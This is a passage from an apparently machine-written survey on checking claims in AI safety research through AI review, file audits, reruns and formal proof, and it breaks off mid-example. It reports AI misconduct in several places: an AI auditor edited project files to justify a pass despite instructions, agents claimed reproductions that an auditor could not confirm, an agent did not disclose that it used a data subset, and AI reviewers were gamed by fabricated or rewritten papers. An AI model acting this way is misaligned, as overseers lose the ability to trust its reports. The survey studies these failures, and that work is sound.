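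Adding more AI reviewers helps only up to a point. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports on a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues of 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. The combined reviews from eight different models still left out between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. Like Jin's study, this one measures agreement with human reviewers, who may be wrong.

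### An overall score is not a verdict on a claim

Many AI reviews end with a score for the whole paper, and some researchers judge AI reviewers by how stable those scores are. In a study at the University of Auckland, Zongrui Yang and colleagues had models review 200 conference papers ten times each. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers. Two other models did so for a little over 30%.

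Voss's view that this is a failure at a reviewer's most basic task seems too harsh, because ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If each run had a 94% chance of giving a paper's usual score, all ten would match for about 54% of the papers (0.94¹⁰). Depending on the model, the scores also stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers. Human committees are hardly more consistent. Kim and colleagues recall two experiments in which NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

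How much scores vary depends a lot on the model. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some newer models' scores barely vary. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rated 24 papers first without and then with their references and appendices, and gave each paper the same rating both times.

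Stable ratings are weak evidence that a reviewer is accurate, because a reviewer can be consistently wrong. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), a reviewer called Jev changed its rating on a second reading for only 5% of papers. But it rated 99% of the 150 papers as at least a weak accept, whereas ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions in 2026.

A review's score can also fail to reflect its text. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes an experiment with 60 papers and three AI reviewers. Planting five wrong numbers in a paper lowered its score by less than 3.5 points out of 100, even though the reviews often quoted the wrong numbers. Deleting the numbers lowered the score slightly less than making them wrong. Anyone who read only the scores would have had almost no warning of the errors. As with the quality scales for medical trials, the grader should ignore the overall score and look at what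 the review says about the claim in question.

### Why a clean textual review is weak evidence

A textual reviewer can catch a false result only if something in the paper or the literature reveals it. An honest mistake often does, because the person who made it wasn't trying to make the rest of the paper fit. But a bug in the analysis code usually produces numbers that agree with each other, because the same code produced all of them. Invented results can be just as consistent. Zhang and Abernethy excluded withdrawn papers whose problem was a bug, unreliable raw data or an error in a core reference, because a reader of the manuscript was unlikely to detect it. Their hit rates therefore don't cover the errors that textual review is least able to catch.

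*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarizes some evidence on the size of this blind spot. Luo and colleagues tested whether an auditor could identify hidden methodological failures in research by AI systems. On a balanced set of cases, the auditor was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the files from the research process. Carlisle also found more problems in trials at *Anaesthesia* when he had the spreadsheets, though they were problems of a different kind.

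This matters more as AI does more of the research. Beel and colleagues examined an automated research system and found that five of its 12 experiments failed to run properly and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or made-up numbers. Language models write fluent, well-organized papers whether or not the experiments worked, so good writing, once at least a faint sign of a careful author, is now a much weaker one.

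AI reviewers have also recommended deliberately unsound papers. In the worst case reported in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, they accepted up to 82% of a set of fabricated submissions. The test was designed to fool them, and no real conference accepted the papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper from the ICML conference, reports that AI reviewers' scores can rise significantly after another AI rewrites a paper without improving the science. If authors can see or guess which reviewer a journal uses, a favorable review is less reliable than the published error rates suggest, because those rates mostly come from papers not adapted to the reviewer.

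A review may also find no fault with a claim because the reviewer never looked at it. The AI reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues raised at most five criticisms per paper, while FactReview's annotators found about 120 claims in a typical paper, so a lack of criticism doesn't show that a claim was checked and passed. For a "supported" verdict, the review should state which passages the reviewer compared or which calculation it repeated. Otherwise, the verdict should be "unverified".

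Negative verdicts from a textual review can be much stronger than positive ones. If a reviewer quotes two sentences from a paper that contradict each other, anyone can confirm the contradiction in a minute, even if the reviewer missed other errors or its scores are unreliable. The same applies to a sum that doesn't add up or a cited paper that contradicts the claim it is cited for. When the complaint depends on the reviewer's opinion of the method, the verdict should stay at "questioned", because AI reviewers often misjudge a field's conventions or exaggerate a small problem in such complaints.

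## Audit: inspecting code, data and logs

An auditor opens the files behind a paper to catch errors that can't be detected from its text. The audit has six steps: get the materials, confirm that they are the version that produced the results, trace each important number to a file, compare the described method with the code, read some of the transcripts, and look for missing runs. This proposed sequence combines steps from several published audits.

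### Getting the right files

Many audits fail at the start because files are missing. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 188 projects by an automated research system, each of which should have included a report, code and results. They could not verify 92 of them. In 79 cases a dataset or trained model was unavailable, in ten the code was missing, and in three there was no report. The researchers rightly called these projects unverifiable rather than inconsistent.

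Human authors often share too little as well. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) found that the proportion of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five leading conferences they studied. They suggest that authors who can't release their code should at least supply experiment logs, which rarely raise legal or privacy problems.

Auditors also need the versions of the files behind the paper's results, because authors often keep changing code after they write the paper. In a worked example by Lan and colleagues, the auditors start by recording the exact saved model, random seeds, hardware, code version and test set. If they later get a different result, they can rule out a mismatched version as the reason. It also helps to open every file. In one of the projects that Shen and colleagues examined, the file that should have held a trained model was a web page.

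### Tracing numbers to files

An AI auditor can easily fill a report with trivial complaints. Udell recommends starting with the claims in the paper's abstract and conclusions, then finding the evidence for each claim and asking what check could change the conclusion.

To check a number, the auditor finds the file it came from and the script that calculated it. If the authors saved the model's answers, the auditor can recalculate the score from them. This still counts as an audit because nobody runs the model again. Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers on two such checks. The check with a short script took about five minutes, and the one with a longer script took 45 minutes to an hour.

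Udell's 50 audits of optimization papers took about 40 minutes each. Each produced a packet that links the paper's claims to code, calculations and candidate findings. The 1,105 candidate findings, about 22 per paper, include these:

- All 48 runs of one comparison method are missing from a paper's files, so nobody can rebuild the figure that depends on them.
- A proof uses ordinary straight-line distance, but the code adds up absolute values instead. As a result, a quantity that should fall according to the proof actually rises.
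- A script divides by the wrong number of samples, which makes every confidence interval 41% too wide. Using half the true number would have this effect, since √2 is about 1.41.

As of August 2026, experts and authors had not yet judged the findings, so it is unknown how many are real or how many errors the audits missed. But findings this specific are quick to check, since anyone with the files can count the runs.

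### Comparing the method with the code

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can compare a paper with its code. It collects 92 real mismatches between the two, taken from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers. In one case, the paper adjusts a network's internal signals with two learned values, but the code first squeezes both values into the range from 0 to 1.

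Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked them to list mismatches between the two. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%). GPT-5 found 70% of 543 artificial mismatches, but it had an advantage because it had created them.

The models were better at avoiding false alarms than at finding mismatches. For 20 of the papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reported mismatches that weren't on their original list. They confirmed 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 85.7% of GPT-5's and 67.0% of those from the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. They then combined all the significant confirmed mismatches into a list of 129. Each of the three models had found between 41% and 56% of them. A mismatch that such a model reports is therefore probably real, but a report of no mismatches is much weaker evidence that there are none.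 Baumgärtner and Gurevych warn that missed mismatches "silently provide false assurance".

The hardest mismatches to find were important details that the code contains but the paper leaves out. A reviewer can search the code for what the paper describes, but has no list of what shouldn't be there. When Udell audited some of her own group's work, for example, the code used an adaptive tuning step that the paper never mentioned. The models also did worse with longer code, and most did worse on the newest papers, which they were less likely to have seen in training. An editor with a new alignment paper has to expect both problems.

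Those models read everything in a single prompt, and newer agents that can search through files would probably do better. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents, without letting them run code, on 1,149 machine learning papers for which users had reported 7,553 reproduction problems. On the ICLR 2026 papers, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, found something related to at least one reported problem for 89.7% of the papers, but it exactly identified only 25.4% of the individual problems.

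The scoring behind the higher figure was lenient, because a finding could count as related if it named the wrong missing file from the right group of files. Li and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 3.5%, but this measures how often the agent still reported a problem after the developers had fixed it, so it is little guide to the accuracy of the agent's other findings. The agent was also better at noticing a wrong setup than a wrong number that caused no visible failure, and such numbers often matter most to a claim.

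Shen and colleagues provide enough detail to calculate both kinds of error. Human checkers found that 28 of the 96 projects they could audit had a mismatch or similar fault visible in the files. Three automated auditors, all running on GPT-5.4, then judged the same projects without knowing this:

| Auditor | Faulty projects flagged | Other projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 |
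| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 |
| Static-Audit | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 |

Shen and colleagues' ReAgent lists each claim with its datasets, settings and reported results, then looks for the matching code. For whole projects, its false support rate was 18% and its coverage was 76%. Static-Audit, which they adapted from a tool for finding somewhat different flaws, caught every faulty project only because it flagged nearly everything. Results depend heavily on the procedure, even when the underlying model is the same. All three auditors may look a little better here than they were, because flagging a faulty project counted as correct even if the auditor gave the wrong reason.

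Reading the code also caught problems that running it did not. Of the 96 projects, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of those 33 had faults in their code. ReAgent found seven of the eight by inspecting the files.

### Fixing the description before the results

Authors can also rewrite a method's description after seeing the results. In their study of AI agents that devised training methods, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by freezing each agent's written description before training.

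Two AI monitors then read the code. One applied fixed rules that barred the agent from using benchmark data, copying training data from itself or another frontier model, or using a larger model to generate data. The other compared the code with the description and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or if the description left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Approval covered only that exact code, so an agent that edited its code needed new approval before it could receive a score.

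This deals with two of the difficulties above, because it makes omissions a reason for rejection and makes clear which version produced the result. The main weakness is that the monitor enforcing the rules ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so both may overlook the same things. Researchers could measure this by planting violations in some of the code and counting how many the monitor approves. In a later check, Chen and colleagues flagged 2.4% of the methods as cheating, none of them among the methods they reported.

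### Reading transcripts and finding missing runs

Alignment experiments often produce more text than anyone can read. Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. A random sample of that size is good for finding common problems but not rare ones. If 10% of transcripts have a fault, the chance that a random sample of 25 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. If only 2% have the fault, the chance is 40%, and the auditor would have to read about 150 to raise it to 95%.

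A sensible plan is to read a random sample of transcripts and then a targeted one. The targeted sample could include the transcripts that contribute most to the headline result, those with scores near the pass mark, and any that the authors excluded. The auditor should report the two samples separately, because faults will probably be more common in the targeted one.

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe authors who train a model several times and report only the best version, or who omit difficult examples from the test. Missing runs can leave traces, such as gaps in the run numbers or a settings file that lists ten random seeds when the results cover six.

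Some omissions are probably innocent. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a report by an AI agent that gave a correlation of 0.66. The paper's auditing system used the full dataset and got 0.72. The agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Those examples gave a weaker result, so the agent is unlikely to have chosen them to flatter its work, but the report still misrepresented what had been measured.

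### Judges, prompts and private transcripts

Many numbers in safety papers are judgments by an AI. In the Petri tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the conversations and graded the target model's behavior. In tests of whether the model could be tricked into helping with something harmful, a clear refusal scored 1, a mostly firm refusal that leaked some help scored 2 to 4, and concrete help scored 8 to 10. Another judge might set these boundaries differently.

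An auditor therefore needs the judge's exact version, instructions and individual verdicts, as well as the transcripts. The auditor should also label a random sample by hand before looking at the judge's labels. Agreement between two AI judges is not a substitute for this check. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tried two judges for SciCoQA. The judges agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.84), but against human labels one had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 87.5% and the other only 70.0%.

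Prompts can matter just as much. Chen and colleagues found that their small models' accuracy on a math test collapsed when the prompt asked for only the final answer. A paper that lists its test questions but not the full prompt is therefore hard to audit. Auditing a test like Petri requires the transcript as well as the full prompt, because the AI invents a new scenario each time and only the transcript shows what it was.

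If a reviewer can't see the transcripts, a claim that depends on how a judge labeled them should stay "unverified", even if all the code is public. Companies may have good reasons to keep transcripts private, for example if they contain dangerous instructions or personal data. In that case, a reviewer who agrees to keep them confidential could read a random sample, as long as the reviewer, not the company, draws it.

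### Auditing interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the parts of a network that produce a behavior, is particularly hard to audit because several explanations can fit the same behavior. Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because of their methods.

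One proposal is a public platform where researchers would post critiques, replications and negative results, and gradually turn the useful lessons into guidelines. Early suggestions include testing a method on a network with random weights, where it should find nothing, and using random examples instead of hand-picked ones. The proposal also includes software that would trace each claim to the plots and assumptions it depends on. If an assumption later proved false, the software would mark as doubtful every claim that relied on it.

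The worked example is an imaginary study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. The researchers use activation patching. They run the model on a normal description and on a "corrupted" one with the key symptoms changed, then copy one component's activity from the normal run into the corrupted one. If the model labels the case as urgent again, they conclude that the component matters. The auditors check the files, read the descriptions and repeat part of the experiment, and everything seems fine.

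The auditors then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent", which can mislead. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that copying a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20% and that of "non-urgent" from 20% to 50%, while other words become less likely. "Urgent" is now twice as likely, yet the model prefers "non-urgent" more strongly than before. The auditors switch to the logit difference, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which here falls from ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69 to ln(0.20/0.50) = −0.92. In the example by Lan and colleagues, this switch reveals that several components that had seemed important have little effect or the opposite effect, so the study's main conclusion fails.

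There is some evidence that AI can do this kind of work. Bai and colleagues built a system that reads and runs the code of interpretability projects, which makes it partly a recomputation tool. On 30 projects, 20 of them by AI agents, it caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had found, and it reported 51 others. For one human-written project, it detected that the code for two of the paper's experiments was missing. Agreement with the experts was above 80%, but it fell to about 45% when the system could not run the code or could read only the report. Some of that drop was inevitable, since several checks tested whether the code ran.

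The 51 extra failures are probably an overcount, because the system ran three times on each project and a check counted as failed if it failed in any run. The human experts were also three of the study's authors, with only one assigned to each project. More worryingly, in early runs the system sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. An AI auditor should therefore have read-only access to the original files.

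### When the files agree and the claim is false

Code can match a paper and still be wrong. Baumgärtner and Gurevych deliberately left ordinary bugs out of SciCoQA, and Shen and colleagues note that a consistent project can still have a flawed design. In one of Udell's candidate findings, a method for filling in missing data was tested only on the entries used to fit it. Even if a paper described that test accurately and the code ran it exactly as described, the result would be weak evidence of how well the method fills in missing entries.

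The files may also be selective or false. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge result files, and that logs can't fully rule out that test data leaked into training. Logs are more trustworthy if a system outside the authors' control saves them as each run finishes, because authors can much more easily leave out a bad run when they put together a folder for submission.

Even with good records, one auditor may not be enough. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers, 13 of them on AI safety and alignment, and published its code, logs and raw outputs. Human reviewers who could inspect these files reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers they reviewed (28%). Of the 140 papers, 95 had at least two reviewers, but the problems were reported in 47 reviews, so at most eight papers had problems reported by more than one reviewer. Some reports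 may have been mistaken, but many reviewers probably missed problems that someone else found in the same files.

An audit that reaches a verdict of "supported" should list the files the reviewer opened and their versions, how many transcripts the reviewer read and how they were chosen, and anything the authors did not supply. A later reviewer can then check what the first one left out.

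## Recomputation: producing the result again

An auditor can confirm that a number matches the authors' files, but somebody has to rerun the experiment to find out whether it gives the same number again. Researchers use "reproduce" for at least four different checks, which catch different errors.

| What the reviewer does | Errors this can reveal | Errors it repeats or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' code | Missing files, code that crashes, numbers the code doesn't produce | Repeats bugs and design flaws |
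| Rebuilds the experiment from the paper's description | Bugs in the authors' code, steps the paper leaves out | Repeats design flaws and adds the reviewer's own mistakes |
| Repeats it with new random seeds or settings | Lucky results, or results that need very particular settings | Repeats bugs and design flaws |
| Tests the finding on new models or data | Claims that are too general | May carry a flawed measure over to the new test |

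Rebuilding a result with new code is the best protection against bugs, because the new code is unlikely to contain the same ones. But a failed rebuild may be the reviewer's fault. *SA-Bench* (2026), which measures how faithfully AI agents rebuild papers, found that the agents tend to use familiar templates instead of following the paper's design.

Udell recommends rebuilding the experiment from the paper, running the released code separately, and comparing the results. If only the released code gives the published number, the reviewer knows to look for a step missing from the paper or a mistake in one of the programs.

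Design flaws can survive all four. One example concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an initial finding that a few good examples reversed the damage almost immediately, then traces most of this quick recovery to the lengths of the responses in the training data. Rerunning the original experiment many times could have produced the same quick recovery, because the response lengths would have stayed the same.

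### When a run counts as evidence

A run can finish without errors and still have nothing to do with the claim. Yue and colleagues therefore gave FactReview a matching rule. A run counts as evidence for a claim only if

(dataset, metric, model) in the run = (dataset, metric, model) in the claim.

A recomputed result counts for or against a paper's claim only if it was produced on the same test portion of the same dataset and measured with the same metric, calculated in the same way.

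An entry in a public reproduction challenge shows why the rule is needed. The paper being reproduced was about training that can make models deceptive and probes that look for signs of deception inside them. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five math problems and recorded that it solved 40% of them. The entry describes this test as "toy-scale", but using more math problems would not have tested the probes either.

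Results are harder to match when the reviewer runs a smaller version of the experiment. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces 310 tasks in which an agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a GPU to replicate a figure from a paper. If the full experiment won't fit within those limits, the agent has to run the most faithful smaller version. This is a sensible way to train agents, but a result from a small model doesn't satisfy the matching rule for a claim about a large one. The reviewer can report the small-model result as evidence for a separate, narrower claim.

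For claims about training, "model" has to include how the researchers trained it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then repeated the training at 3% of the default learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step changes the model). At the lower rate, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared, but the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the training task. A reviewer who used the right dataset, metric and base model but a different learning rate could easily have concluded that the original finding was false.

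### Judging a numerical gap

Even a matching run rarely gives exactly the published number. Yue and colleagues treat a result as inconsistent only when the gap clearly exceeds the variation the paper reports. If the paper reports none, the reviewer has to measure it with repeated runs.

Suppose a paper reports that a monitor catches 84% of sabotage attempts. This is the average of five training runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. A reviewer trains the monitor once more and gets 80%. If seeds are the only source of variation, the 95% range for a single new run is

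84 ± 2.78 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5) = 84 ± 6.1,

or about 78% to 90%. (The 2.78 is the standard multiplier when the spread comes from five runs.) The reviewer's 80% is within this range, so it is no reason to doubt the paper.

The reviewer then trains the monitor four more times and gets 79%, 83%, 78% and 81%. The average of all five runs is 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The gap between the two averages is 3.8 points, and its 95% interval is

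3.8 ± 2.31 × √(2²/5 + 1.9²/5) = 3.8 ± 2.9,

or about 1 to 7 points. Luck with the seeds is now an unlikely explanation, even though the new average is almost the same as the single result that raised no alarm. The reviewer should mark the 84% figure as "questioned" and look for a cause, such as a different software version.

The verdict still depends on what the paper claims. If it claims only that the monitor catches at least three quarters of sabotage attempts, the new runs support that claim, because the 95% interval for their average catch rate is about 78% to 83%.

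The reviewer also needs to know whether a "±" in the paper is a standard deviation or a standard error. With five runs, a standard deviation of 2 corresponds to a standard error of only 0.9, so a reviewer who mistakes the standard error for the standard deviation could take ordinary variation for a failure. New seeds also don't capture every source of chance variation. If all ten runs use the same 200 test transcripts, the intervals don't show how well the monitor would do on other transcripts.

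The choice of seed affected the results in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, which trained Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code and on secure code, then compared the two versions' alignment on a ten-point scale. With one seed, the insecure version scored 0.99 points worse, which was not statistically significant. With another seed, it scored 2.06 points worse, which was highly significant. A reviewer with only one run could have reported either result. Reading the smaller gap as "no effect" would also have been a mistake, since the insecure version scored worse with both seeds.

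### What running the code added in FactReview

Yue and colleagues tried to run the code for 28 of the papers in their study, with a limit of one hour per paper and access to one GPU. Most of the attempts ended before they produced usable evidence:

| Stage reached | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code was available | 28 |
| FactReview had the files it needed and set up the software | 19 |
| At least one experiment finished | 14 |
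| FactReview obtained the number it was looking for | 11 |
| The result matched a claim and counted as evidence | 8 |

Six of the 14 papers with a finished experiment therefore gave no valid evidence about any claim. A review that reports only that "the code ran" could be about one of those six.

FactReview can repair software versions, file paths and launch commands, but it can't change the model, data or evaluation. It makes at most three rounds of repairs and records every change. The repairs raised the number of usable results from 24 to 36 out of 56 planned tasks, with the last round adding only one.

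When Yue and colleagues turned execution off, the false support rate on these papers rose from 6.5% to 8.0%, and coverage fell from 80.0% to 76.8%. The papers contained 510 faulty or doubtful claims and 680 sound ones, so FactReview wrongly supported about eight more claims and failed to support about 22 more sound ones. The effect is modest, but it is averaged over all 28 papers, including the 20 where execution produced no usable evidence, so the benefit was probably larger for the claims that a run tested.

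Model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper across the whole study. For papers with a completed experiment, the average total was $14.40, including $10.30 for computing. Papers that need days of training would cost far more.

One of the 28 papers describes a system that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview planned seven experiments for this paper, but only one finished at first, and two rounds of repairs raised the total to three.

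In one experiment, FactReview kept the buildings and random seed fixed and changed the instruction from "university campus" to "industrial district". The program produced textures both times, but the descriptions that reached the renderer, the part that draws the scene, were identical. A reviewer who checked only that the program ran might have missed this. The likely reason, suggested by an earlier look at the code, is that the program picks these descriptions from a predefined list.

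A simpler AI reviewer, which assessed the paper in one pass without running anything, marked the claim of text control as "supported", while FactReview marked it as "questioned". "Questioned" seems right, since two instructions are too few to show that the text never has any effect. The experiment was still a good test because its result would have been different if the instruction had controlled the textures.

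FactReview also checked the paper's image quality score, for which lower is better. The paper reports 368.72, but two new runs gave 392.46 and 390.18. The gap is about ten times the difference between the new runs, and FactReview found no explanation in the reference images or settings. It marked this claim as "questioned" too. With only two runs on one machine, the cause could still lie in FactReview's own setup.

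### How well AI agents reproduce research

AI agents are now very good at rerunning code that is known to work. CORE-Bench gives an agent a paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best agent in the original study solved 21% of the hardest tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent now solves all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and that the next four each solve 97.4%.

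Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the old tasks and possible shortcuts in 20, such as answers an agent could read from an existing file. A reviewer should therefore delete or hide old results before a rerun. In repeated tests, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing would.

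Rebuilding a paper without its code is much harder. PaperBench tested agents on this task with 20 papers from ICML 2024, and the best agent initially scored 21%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that on a smaller set of the papers, an agent scored 27% and people scored 41%. Those results date from early 2025, and the survey found no later ones.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to late 2026. It tested whether four agents could reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The researchers chose each result and set the acceptable margin of error before any agent started. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the papers' code, data and trained models were available. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code.

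Even the 41% is far below the scores on CORE-Bench, which includes only papers whose code somebody had already run successfully. The agents also differed. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents would probably do better.

The failures were often avoidable. In failed attempts, agents used an average of only 29% of their allotted GPU time. Their most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In the successful attempts that required rebuilding a method, agents checked the rebuilt part before using much computing time on it.

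In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target number. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the cause was the agent, the random seed or the hardware. The paper itself could also have been wrong. A failed reproduction by an agent should therefore usually leave a claim "unverified". The failure becomes a reason to doubt the claim if the same setup has first reproduced another number from the paper, which shows that the setup works.

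An agent's own report of success also needs checking. The agents claimed 128 reproductions, but an AI auditor that read their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had ten confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. In nine attempts, the agent repeated a number from the authors' files. Bai and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding the original report from the agent that reran the experiment. A second agent then compared the results.

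Each attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. At such prices, mass replication is becoming practical. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers. An automated judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. These figures aren't error rates for the papers, because some tests were very small and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

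### Two replications in alignment research

As part of their study, Schreiber and Goldstein replicated a result reported by Betley and colleagues in 2025, that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They repeated the training and found more misalignment on all six of their tests. The increase was 13.4 percentage points on their own benchmark of 240 prompts and 23.1 points on a test of deception.

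The replication is stronger evidence that the effect exists than that it is as large as first reported. Betley and colleagues based their headline rate of 20% on eight questions they chose afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. A new set of prompts avoids the selection that rerunning the eight questions would have repeated.

Schreiber and Goldstein then tried the same training on 12 open models. Only two, both very large, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one seed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models that found misalignment rates well under 1%. These results count against a general claim that training on insecure code makes language models misaligned, though they don't contradict the result for GPT-4o.

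Interpretability provides a less successful example. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model seemed to pick "rabbit" as the next rhyme before starting the second line, since the researchers found signs of the word at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, they inserted a different planned word into the model's internal activity, and 70% of the lines then ended with that word.

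Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same mechanism in four small open models and separated the finding into three claims: that the intervention works at a single position in the text, that this position is the line break, and that the model represents the planned word there before writing the line.

Only the claim about a single position held up. In all seven combinations of model and analysis tool, the intervention worked at one position, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme. Steering the model at the line break usually made the inserted word the first word of the new line and didn't change the rhyme. Jacopin also replaced the model's entire internal activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four without the replacement, a difference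 too small for the test to detect reliably.

Jacopin calls this a limit on how far the finding extends rather than a refutation, and the matching rule leads to the same conclusion. The models were much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Jacopin had to find the relevant internal features by a different method. Another team has reported rhyme planning in open models and argues that it appears as models get larger. The claim about Claude therefore remains "unverified" by this test, though the result would count against a claim that all language models plan rhymes at the line break.

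### Obstacles in safety work

Jacopin could not repeat the original experiment because both the model and the tool used to analyze it were proprietary. The original report also omitted the strength of the intervention. In Jacopin's tests the best strength ranged from 1 to 25, so even someone with access to the model would have had to guess it.

Models can also become unavailable. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported in June that the public could not use Claude Fable 5 because of a US export-control directive. Access returned on July 1, according to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026). If a company permanently retires a version, outsiders can no longer rerun tests of it, and testing its successor only provides evidence about a different model.

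A reviewer may test the wrong model without realizing it. According to R&D World, Claude Fable 5.1 sends flagged life-science questions from general users to Opus 5. An outsider who reran a test of biological risk through the public service might therefore measure Opus 5 instead. The review should record which model produced each answer, or state that the reviewer couldn't tell.

Hazardous test data creates a similar problem. If researchers can't publish their questions about weapons, an outsider can write new ones, but these form a different dataset, so failing to get the same score would be weak evidence against the original claim. Checking that claim would take the kind of confidential review that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.

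The computation required is a smaller obstacle for many papers than it might seem. RECLAIM allowed agents up to 96 hours on a high-end GPU for its largest experiments. The agents reproduced only one result in 48 attempts at these experiments, but they used just 6.2% of the available time. However, the benchmark excluded anything larger, and a reviewer can't retrain a frontier model. Chen suggests running a reduced set of tests on papers that need a lot of computation and a full-scale check on a sample. The reduced tests can catch broken code, but they don't confirm a claim about the full-sized model.

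When only the company can run a model, the reviewer could supply new test questions and random seeds, and the company could return every raw output. This would be weaker than an independent run, because the reviewer would have to trust the company to use the right model and send back all the results. If the company refuses, or the model no longer exists, the reviewer can at most audit the saved outputs.

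## Formal proof: what a machine-checked result settles

A theorem usually covers infinitely many cases, so no number of successful runs can establish it. A formal proof can, because a computer checks it down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Programs that do this checking are called proof assistants, and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians.

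### How a proof assistant works

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. A statement expresses a claim, such as "there are infinitely many primes", exactly in Lean's language. The proof gives Lean instructions for deriving the statement, and Lean expands them into a long series of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that no proof counts until the kernel has accepted it. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof, or most of Lean's own code.

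Mathematics in Lean normally relies on three axioms. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, another is the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as a single object. Authors can add axioms, or write "sorry" where a proof is missing. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any "sorry" appears in that list.

Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labor. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In August of that year, *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) presented 50 recent theorems from a leading journal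 as a challenge. Within seven weeks, people using AI systems had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them. An editor can now realistically ask for a formal proof of a theorem in an alignment paper.

### A proved theorem with the wrong meaning

In an invented example, an author wants to prove that an AI agent never spends more than its budget, and writes this:

```
theorem never_overspends (budget spent : Nat) :
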